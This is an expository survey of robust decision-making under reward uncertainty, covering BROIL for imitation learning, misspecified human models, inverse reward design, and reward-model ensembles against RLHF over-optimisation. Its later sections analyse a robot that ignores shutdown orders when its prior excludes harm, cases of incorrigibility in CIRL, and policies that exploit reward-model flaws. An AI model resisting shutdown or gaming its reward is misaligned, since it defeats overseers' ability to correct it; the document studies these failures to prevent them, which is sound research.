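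Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derive the best temperature for a simplified transformer on linear tasks. If the pretraining temperature, input variance and task variance are all 1, it is approximately

$$\tau^*\approx a+\frac{1}{l}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+ad\Big)$$

where a, b and σ² are the variances of the inputs, task coefficients and noise at test time, d is the number of inputs and l is the context length. With 50 inputs, a context of 1,000 and a noise variance of 0.01, the best temperature is 1.05 if nothing shifts. Doubling the input variance raises it to 2.10, because larger inputs produce larger scores. Doubling the task variance hardly changes it.

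In simulations with 50 inputs, a shift in the task distribution mattered less as the context grew, as expected of a Bayesian predictor. The error caused by a shift in the covariance of the inputs persisted, but adjusting the temperature brought the error back close to the Bayes optimum. Demir and Doğan also tested Llama2-7B, a 2023 language model, on science questions with some wrong answers among the examples. In one test, 60% of the examples had wrong labels. In another, they fixed the number of examples at six and varied the share of wrong labels. Averaged over 12 runs, a suitable temperature improved accuracy in both tests, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong labels.

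The formula requires the variances of the test distribution. For language models, Demir and Doğan replace the formula with a rule of thumb based on the mean and variance of the attention scores. Either way, the adjustment corrects for one particular shift and does not protect against a set of shifts.

### Widening the prior or solving for the worst case

Adding a new family of tasks to pretraining has little downside when a user can supply many examples. If the family has a 1% share, the odds start at 99 to 1 against it. If each example is twice as likely under the new family as under the others, seven examples make the odds slightly favor it. The network must also learn to predict well on tasks it sees only 1% of the time, which takes more pretraining and perhaps a larger model. Ma and colleagues suggest fine-tuning for a particular use if the network or its pretraining data are too small,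 if the shift is large, or if the new tasks are outside the prior's support.

A worst-case rule needs a set of priors and a search for the worst one, like the linear programme that Qiu and Luedtke's adversary solves in every round. But the designer doesn't have to guess how often each kind of task should appear, because the adversary picks the proportions on which the rule does worst. This is useful when there are few examples. With a broad prior, the designer chooses the proportions, and a difficult but rare family of tasks has little influence on the training loss.

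Neither method adds tasks the designer left out of both the simulator and the set. A Wasserstein ball can include some of them, because it allows tasks close to those in pretraining. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, bound a transformer's worst-case error over such a ball and conclude that the largest shift it can tolerate grows with the square root of m, the size of its attention heads. In their synthetic tests, with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerated shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45. But their theory assumes that the trained network computes the same ridge regression for every m. The error of that regression can't depend on m, so the evidence that size helps comes from the experiments.

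More examples also fail to help when they can't settle part of the question, as in the labour supply problem. A transformer pretrained on simulated labour markets would give an answer that depended on how its simulator distributed elasticities within the identified set, however long its context. In this case, taking the worst case over the unidentified part of the prior still adds protection.

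## Robots that infer rewards from demonstrations

A robot that learns by watching people also faces questions that its data leave open, because many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a household robot can reach the kitchen by a short cut across a rug or by a detour that only touches the rug's edge. The rug may be hard-wearing, may wear slightly with each crossing, or may be fragile. Each possibility corresponds to a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much people want them. The table gives the robot's probabilities and each route's total reward, or return:

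| | Hard-wearing | Slight wear | Fragile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Return from the short cut | 10 | 8 | −20 | 6.4 |
| Return from the detour | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 |

A robot that maximises the mean return takes the short cut and accepts a 10% chance of ruining the rug, while one that maximises the worst-case return would take the detour even if the chance of a fragile rug were one in a million. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) proposed BROIL, a method between these extremes, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*.

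### From demonstrations to a posterior over rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The Bayesian version starts from a prior over reward functions R and needs a likelihood, which here is a model of how people act if R is what they want. Brown and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person in state s takes action a with probability

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R(s,b)}}$$

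Q_R(s, a) is the discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. People sometimes make mistakes under this model, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, and a higher β makes all mistakes rarer. At β = 10, the value used in the experiments, someone choosing between actions worth 1 and 0.8 picks the better one 88% of the time.

Suppose a second reward function makes the two actions equally good, and so predicts that the person will pick each one half the time. Each time the person picks the first action, the odds in favour of the first reward function grow by a factor of 0.88/0.5, or 1.76. Five such choices multiply the odds by about 17.

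The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so the computer draws samples from it. Brown and colleagues draw 2,000 reward functions. Sampling is slow for complex tasks because the computer must solve the decision problem again for each candidate reward function.

### Conditional value at risk as a worst case

BROIL applies conditional value at risk (CVaR) to returns instead of costs, so it averages the lowest returns. For the short cut, the worst 20% consists of the 10% chance of a fragile rug and another 10% from the next worst possibility, slight wear. The average return is (−20 + 8)/2 = −6. For the detour, it is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5.

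CVaR is also a worst case over an ambiguity set. Let 1 − α be the fraction of cases in the average, pᵢ the posterior probability of reward function i, and xᵢ the return under it. An opponent picks new probabilities qᵢ but may not multiply any of the old ones by more than 1/(1 − α):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_q\sum_i q_ix_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{p_i}{1-\alpha},\qquad\sum_i q_i=1$$

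For the worst 20%, the opponent can multiply each probability by at most 5. If the robot takes the short cut, the opponent raises the probability of a fragile rug from 0.1 to 0.5 and puts the remaining 0.5 on slight wear, which again gives −6.

Brown and colleagues compute CVaR from another formula, which suits optimisation better:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_\sigma\Big\{\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i\max(\sigma-x_i,0)\Big\}$$

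To see that the two formulas agree, take any q that the opponent may choose and any number σ. Then

$$\sum_i q_ix_i=\sigma-\sum_i q_i(\sigma-x_i)\;\ge\;\sigma-\sum_i q_i\max(\sigma-x_i,0)\;\ge\;\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i\max(\sigma-x_i,0)$$

The first inequality holds because replacing negative terms with zero can only increase the sum we subtract, and the second follows from the limit on qᵢ. Both are equalities when σ is the return at the edge of the worst fraction (8 for the short cut) and the opponent puts as much probability as it can on returns below σ and the rest on σ.

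### The BROIL objective and its linear programme

BROIL chooses the policy π with the highest weighted sum of mean and CVaR:

$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[x(\pi)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[x(\pi)]$$

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian choice. In the rug example, the short cut is better by 1.5 on the mean and worse by 10.5 on CVaR, so the two routes tie when 1.5λ = 10.5(1 − λ), or λ = 0.875. The robot takes the short cut when λ is above that value.

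The weighted sum equals the lowest mean return over all mixtures that give weight λ to the posterior and 1 − λ to one of the opponent's reweightings. These mixtures form an epsilon-contamination set with ε = 1 − λ, so a designer who sets λ = 0.875 allows for 12.5% contamination.

To find the best policy, Brown and colleagues use a linear programme. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. The return under reward function Rᵢ is the sum of u(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a), or Rᵢᵀu for short. The programme is

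$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\lambda\sum_i p_iR_i^{\top}u+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_iz_i\Big)$$

subject to

$$z_i\ge\sigma-R_i^{\top}u,\quad z_i\ge0,\quad u\ge0,\quad \sum_a u(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a')$$

Each zᵢ measures how far the return falls below σ. The last constraint makes the visits to each state match the arrivals from the starting distribution p₀ and from other states. In state s, the robot then takes action a with probability u(s, a) divided by the sum of u(s, b) over all actions b.

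The opponent picks one reweighting for the whole task, like the one-time adversary in the investment problem. Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions because the reward function does not affect which values of u are possible. Solving a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time spent sampling the posterior.

### Tests on grids, robots and a video game

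Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on a problem in which a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving an old part in place usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal. The policy never replaced a part with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 and CVaR over the worst 1%, it sometimes replaced parts in the two middle states of wear and always replaced them in the last.

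In a second test, the robot saw a single demonstration, in which someone walked to an exit over white cells and avoided red ones. The demonstration did not show how bad the red cells were. With λ = 0, the robot still cut through one red cell, because a long walk over white cells might be penalised too. When the researchers instead measured each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, the robot avoided red cells completely at λ = 0, because a reward function that penalises red cells makes the short cut score badly relative to the demonstrator's all-white path.

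Two earlier methods did worse than BROIL on both mean and CVaR in this second version. But the researchers evaluated every method under the same sampled posterior that BROIL optimises against. The linear programme finds the best possible trade-off between mean and CVaR for that posterior, so no other method could have beaten BROIL on these measures.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

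1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the recorded runs under every sampled reward function to estimate each xᵢ.
3. Find σ by trying each xᵢ in the CVaR formula.
4. Adjust the policy to raise a weighted sum of the returns. The weight is λpᵢ if xᵢ is above σ, and pᵢ(λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)) otherwise.

The last step gives too much weight to a reward function whose return is exactly σ. For the short cut with λ = 0, it gives slight wear a weight of 1.5 instead of the 0.5 it has in the true worst case. The excess is small with hundreds of equally likely samples but can matter with a few. Javed and colleagues also found that training could become unstable near λ = 0, probably because the weights change abruptly at σ.

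In two tests, robots learned from a few pairs of demonstrations that a person had ranked. In the first, a simulated robot had to collect trash without entering a grey border area. In the second, a robot arm had to reach a target without crossing a region that no demonstration had entered.

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey area | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in unknown region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
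| Copy the demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| Optimise the most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Optimise the mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

In a boxing video game, BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it took, and no other method had a margin above 1.7. The mean-reward method uses the same posterior as BROIL, so comparing them isolates the effect of hedging. For the arm, the difference at the target is negligible compared with the standard deviation of about 60 steps. For the trash and boxing tasks, the researchers reported the λ that worked best, but a designer who did not know the true reward could not have chosen λ this way.

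Hedging helped in these tests because the posterior was still wide. The sampled rewards for the arm's unknown region ranged from −1 to 1, even though their mean was positive. Similar objectives can hedge over an ensemble of reward models for a language model.

### A posterior that leaves out the danger

Now suppose that the robot gives zero probability to a fragile rug and keeps the relative odds of the other two possibilities. The short cut's mean return is 9.3, against 5 for the detour, and its CVaR over the worst 20% is 8, also against 5. The short cut scores higher on both measures for any choice of λ or α, because multiplying the fragile rug's zero probability by any factor leaves it at zero.

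The hedge fails even when the probability is above zero, if it is below about 2.2%, because the short cut then has the higher CVaR over the worst 20%. Sampling can also leave out a possibility. If its posterior probability is 1 in 10,000, then 2,000 independent samples miss it 82% of the time.

A wrong model of people can make the probability fall this far. Suppose the rug is fragile, and the robot watches someone whose wheelchair does not fit through the detour. She crosses the rug because she has no other route, but the robot assumes she could have taken the detour. It applies the Boltzmann model to whole routes, with β = 0.1. Under this model, people cross a hard-wearing rug 62% of the time, a slightly wearing one 57% and a fragile one 8%, so the robot treats every crossing as strong evidence that the rug is not fragile.

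| Crossings seen | Probability of a fragile rug | Worst 20%: short cut / detour | Worst 5%: short cut / detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −6.0 / 4.5 | −20.0 / 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 5.9 / 4.9 | −0.4 / 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 7.7 / 5.0 | 6.8 / 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 8.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 5.0 |

The correct probability stays at 0.10, because she would have crossed any rug. After one crossing, the robot's probability is 0.015. An opponent limited to a factor of 5 can raise it only to 0.075, so the ambiguity set no longer contains the correct posterior. A factor of 20 is enough for one misleading demonstration but not two, because the error compounds with each demonstration while the limit stays the same.

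### Choices that people did not have

A person's choice set is the set of demonstrations she could have given. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee but can't keep the cup level. If the robot assumes she could have kept it level, it concludes that she wants to spill the coffee. They prove that when a person always gives the best demonstration she can, a robot that overestimates her choice set can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it learns nothing in the worst case. They therefore compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler alternatives, such as noisy versions of the same movement.

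Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, suggest erring in the opposite direction. They simulated robots in small grid worlds, with 24 runs for each kind of error, and measured regret relative to a robot that knew the true choice set:

| Robot's assumed choice set | Could the person give the best demonstration? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
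| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

In the last case, the person's demonstration can be the worst option in the robot's assumed choice set, and the robot then infers roughly the opposite of what the person wants. The largest regret was 24.7. The robot is less likely to make this mistake when the assumed set is large, because the set then usually includes something worse than what the person did.

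The papers give conflicting advice partly because they use different criteria. Freedman and colleagues average over randomly drawn choice sets, while Jonnavittula and Losey consider the worst case. The papers also disagree about robots that assume too small a choice set. These robots tended to be overconfident in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that they should be underconfident. Their proof assumes a perfectly rational person, whereas the simulated robots allowed for mistakes. The person in the wheelchair has fewer options than the robot assumes, so a smaller choice set is safer for her, even though the robot then learns little from her.

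### How accurate the model of people must be

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in the behavioural model still let a learner with unlimited data infer a good enough reward function. If the reward function only has to produce the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of mistakes, provided that people take the best actions most often in every state. If the reward function must also rank all other policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β. A model in which people always act optimally tolerates no error under either standard.

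Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the resulting errors can be. Their distance between two reward functions is 0 if both rank all policies identically and 1 if their rankings are exactly reversed. They prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can make the distance between the inferred and true rewards close to 1.

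This can happen when a person is nearly indifferent between two options. At β = 10, someone for whom tea is worth 0.001 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, which puts the inferred reward at a distance of 1 from the true one. But serving the wrong drink loses only 0.001 of reward. The distance does not reflect how small this loss is because it does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

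Their result on discounting is harder to dismiss. If the learner assumes a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics, the distance can reach at least 0.5. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.98. Any reward function can be modified by adding 990 for entering a certain room, subtracting 10 for each further step inside, and subtracting 1,000 for leaving. At 0.99 these changes always cancel, so the learner predicts the same behaviour with or without them, and its choice between the two reward functions depends only on its prior, as in the labour supply example. At 0.98, a visit of one step adds 990 − 980 = 10, so a robot with the modified reward function might walk in and out forever.

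Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward when actions are continuous. But their construction changes the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data, much like the reply times measured to the millisecond in the earlier email example. They consider this unlikely in practice. Under an extra condition, the expected error in the reward parameters θ is at most proportional to the error in the model:

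$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

Here π* is the person's true behaviour, π̃ is the learner's model of it, and both depend on the reward parameters. The condition is strong log-concavity, and c measures its strength. Roughly, once an action starts to become less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

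The simulated demonstrators discounted future rewards too heavily, misjudged the dynamics or were still learning the task. Another demonstrator was a policy trained to imitate ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. In every test, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the demonstrator became more accurate. The learner had to infer only one number in each test, such as the position of the landing pad.

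The guarantee can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it gives an upper bound of 500 nats on the KL divergence. Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders.

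The disagreement depends largely on which reward functions the learner considers. If the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, the learner cannot infer a strange reward for entering a room. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions may remove some of their counterexamples, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

### Inverse reward design and the off switch

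Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to keep the posterior wide in *Inverse Reward Design*. An engineer writes a reward function R̃ and checks that it produces good behaviour in some training environments. The robot treats R̃ as evidence about the true reward function R instead of taking it literally:

$$P(R\mid\tilde R)\;\propto\;P(R)\,\frac{e^{\beta x_R(\tilde\pi)}}{Z(R)}$$

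π̃ is the behaviour that R̃ produces in the training environments, and x_R(π̃) is its return under R. Z(R) adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions that the engineer could have written. If none of the training rooms had a rug, the value of a rug affects neither the exponential nor Z(R), so a fragile rug keeps its prior probability of 0.10. A robot that took R̃ literally might treat the rug as ordinary floor. Brown and colleagues list inverse reward design as one source of a posterior for BROIL, and with this posterior BROIL takes the detour at any λ below 0.875. But the method cannot help if the robot has no way to represent a rug or if its prior already excludes a fragile one.

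A missing possibility can also affect whether the robot obeys an order to stop. Suppose the robot is about to cross the rug and someone tells it to switch off, which has a return of 0. People give this order in 99% of cases where crossing would do harm, and by mistake in 1% of other cases. The order is then evidence about the rug:

| Probability of a fragile rug before the order | After the order | Expected return from crossing | Robot's choice |
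|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.92 | −17.6 | Switches off |
| 0.0003 | 0.03 | 8.6 | Crosses |
| 0 | 0 | 9.3 | Crosses |

The middle row shows the robot that watched three misleading crossings. If mistaken orders are independent, a second order raises the robot's probability to 0.74, and it switches off. A robot that starts with a probability of zero never switches off, however many orders it receives, because it treats every order as a mistake.

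In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot and a person share a reward function that only the person knows. He constructs cases in which an error in the robot's family of reward functions removes its incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argues that obedience to these commands should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, rather than that of the entire prior.

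## Language models tuned with an ensemble of reward models

Developers of language models also infer what people want from their behavior, usually from which of two responses they choose. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single reward function to these choices and discards any uncertainty about it. Some researchers represent this uncertainty by training several reward models and treating their scores as a distribution over rewards.

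### From comparisons to a tuned model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the procedure in statistical terms. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then train a reward model r on people's comparisons of two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt x, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y\text{ preferred to }y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

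A response that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons. Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt would not change them.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy π, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

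The reference model π_ref is usually the fine-tuned model from the first step, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving far from it. The best policy tilts the reference model exponentially towards high rewards:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A 1-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of a response by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25, so a small error in the reward can have a large effect when β is small.

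### Over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of such errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label the comparisons, trained other reward models on those labels, and tuned policies against them. As a policy moved away from the reference model, its gold reward rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which the true reward falls as the learned reward rises.

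For example, suppose a developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, a method called best-of-n. The reward model scores ordinary responses correctly, and their quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. But one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw and scores 10, although its true quality is 0.

| Responses sampled | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
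|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.2 |

With 100 samples, the exploit rarely appears and selection mostly finds better responses. With 1,000, it appears 63% of the time and always wins.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it raised the learned reward at a given distance from the reference model but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that distance. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't identify which high scores are wrong.

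### A worst-case reward for each response

If several reward models have different flaws, their disagreement may reveal that the language model is exploiting one of those flaws. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger compared three ways to combine the reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues derive all three from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), a theoretical preprint without experiments.

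They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p that gives each ensemble member equal weight. An opponent may replace p with any distribution Q but pays β for each nat of KL divergence. The KL dual from the labour example, with the signs reversed, gives the robust reward:

$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}}=\min_Q\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert p)\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$$

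When β is very large, the opponent stays close to p and the robust reward is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the robust reward approaches the minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the robust reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), so β determines the multiple of the variance, 1/(2β), that Coste and colleagues had to tune.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4. The table shows how the other results depend on β, and its last column uses an optimistic version of the formula.

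| β | Opponent's probability of −1 | Robust reward | Normal formula | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| 0.25 | Over 0.99 | −0.60 | −1.80 | 1.94 |

At β = 1, the normal formula is not cautious enough because it doesn't account for how lopsided the scores are. At β = 0.25, it gives −1.8, although no member gives a score below −1. The exact formula never gives a value below the lowest score.

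Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, which provide too little data to estimate anything beyond the mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. The example suggests some caution about this default, because for these ten scores the normal formula gives a value below the lowest score whenever β is less than a third. On the other hand, the exact formula assumes that the true reward can't be lower than the lowest score, because a KL opponent can't put probability outside the baseline's support.

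The same β controls both the opponent and the policy's KL penalty here, though Hahami and colleagues note that the two could use different values. The opponent acts on each response separately, like an (s,a)-rectangular adversary in control problems. It can rely on different reward models for different responses, whereas BROIL's opponent must choose one reweighting for the whole task.

This makes arbitrary offsets a practical problem. If two reward models agree on every comparison but one scores everything 3 points lower, the minimum rule uses only the lower-scoring model, and the variance rule counts the offset as disagreement. Developers can prevent this by centring each model's scores. Training on regret instead of reward would also cancel an offset that is constant for each prompt.

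### Why one Bayesian reading rewards uncertainty

The optimistic column comes from a Bayesian argument in the same preprint. It treats success as a random event with probability e^(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible value is 0. Taking the reference model as the prior over responses and conditioning on success gives the usual RLHF policy when r is known. When r is uncertain, one averages the probability of success over p, and the effective reward becomes

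$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$$

Another response scores 1 under all ten models. With β = 1 and a highest possible reward of 2, the disputed response succeeds with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × e⁻³ = 0.81, and the undisputed one with probability e⁻¹ = 0.37. The optimistic reading multiplies the odds of the disputed response relative to the undisputed one by 2.2. The mean multiplies them by 1.5, and the robust reward multiplies them by 0.56.

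Both readings start from the same p but make different assumptions about how the reward arises. In the Bayesian reading, the reward is drawn at random from p, independently of the policy. Conditioning on success makes high rewards more likely and lowers the probability of a reward of −1 from 0.2 to 0.01. In the robust reading, an opponent picks the distribution to hurt the policy, and the probability of −1 rises to 0.83.

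The ordinary Bayes rule maximises the RLHF objective averaged over p. Because the objective is linear in the reward, this is the same as using the mean reward, with no adjustment for uncertainty. If p were correct for every response the policy might find, the mean would be the right choice even after an extensive search. The argument for pessimism is that p is probably wrong, and that the search favours responses whose rewards p overestimates.

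### Early tests of reward ensembles

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design and tested best-of-n and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For best-of-n, they generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. Under best-of-n, they found no over-optimisation with the minimum and variance rules, but they did find it with the mean when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it.

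This design favours ensembles because the labels come from the gold model, apart from random noise, so they can't contain a bias that human raters share but the gold standard lacks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replicated the rise and fall of the gold reward under PPO, using 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. It found that one model with three separate output layers also reduced overoptimisation, with much less computation than three full models.

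*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members also differed in their pretraining seed. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better. However, some forms of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

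In the best-of-n example, suppose five reward models each have a different flaw. A response that exploits one of these flaws scores 10 on one model and 0 on the other four, for a mean of 2 and a minimum of 0. If all five models share the flaw, both the mean and the minimum are 10. The robust formula also gives 10, at any β, because the opponent can only choose among models that all score the response 10.

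### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every reward model. If every reward model scores a response 2, its true quality may be 2, or it may be 0 with a shared error of 2. In both cases, the scores are the same and the disagreement is zero.

Partly shared errors also limit what an ensemble can achieve. If J models have errors with equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent models:

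$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation of errors | 4 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly an averaged ensemble converges when its members come from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. Averaging over more runs cancels out the differences between them. But if every run is trained on ratings from people who prefer long answers, the averaged reward will also favor long answers.

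Different model families can fail together too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for a solution to a maths problem was the average judgement of four models: the one that wrote the solution and three from other families. Accuracy improved at first but declined with longer training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The researchers tested only the average. Using the lowest of the four judgements might have worked better if some of the models still recognised the bad solutions.

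Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining the scores of five reward models, which they used to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. A perfect selector would have chosen a correct answer for about 37% of the problems. Choosing by mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0%, and choosing by minimum score or with a variance penalty gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. On average, the ensemble still beat single models by 2.8 percentage points. The test was hard for any rule because the small model that generated the answers was right only 3% of the time.

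Methods that penalise uncertainty usually rely on errors being larger where measured uncertainty is larger. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) makes this explicit by assuming that the average reward error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. A large error shared by all the models and raters would violate the assumption.

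### Bayesian reward models in 2026

A single reward model can also represent its own uncertainty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write the reward as a sum over many learned features. Each term is the feature's strength in the response multiplied by the feature's overall weight. The strengths and weights are all non-negative, and their priors push most of them towards zero, which should discourage the model from relying on superficial features such as length.

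The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of reward model predicted correctly, after training a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 comparisons:

| Test set | Single model | Ensemble | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training data | 68.8 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3 | 72.2 | 83.6 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 65.2 | 72.5 |

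On pairs where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. This is good evidence that the prior helps, but the method doesn't take a worst case, and its advantage comes from a better baseline.

The results for tuned policies are less convincing. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points for two language models over eight benchmarks. But the benchmark scores they list give average gains of 7.5 points for the first model (from 67.5 to 75.0) and only 0.2 for the second (from 62.1 to 62.3). Two benchmarks account for 94% of the first model's gain. Four of the five competing methods have higher averages on the second model. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of responses from the first model, and preferred the tuned version in 51% of judgements and the original in 31%. They didn't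 compare the tuned version with a policy tuned on an ordinary reward model.

In *RewardUQ* (2026), a team at ETH Zurich compared ensembles with Bayesian methods on accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates. A Bayesian linear layer on top of a fixed language model scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model had a larger effect than the method, and both of these methods did much better when they started from a model already trained to predict rewards. The team did not tune any policies, so the comparison doesn't show which method best prevents over-optimisation.

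The Bayesian layer shows how narrow such an uncertainty estimate can be. If z is the vector of features that the language model computes for a response, the uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_i (z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^{\top}+\lambda I$$

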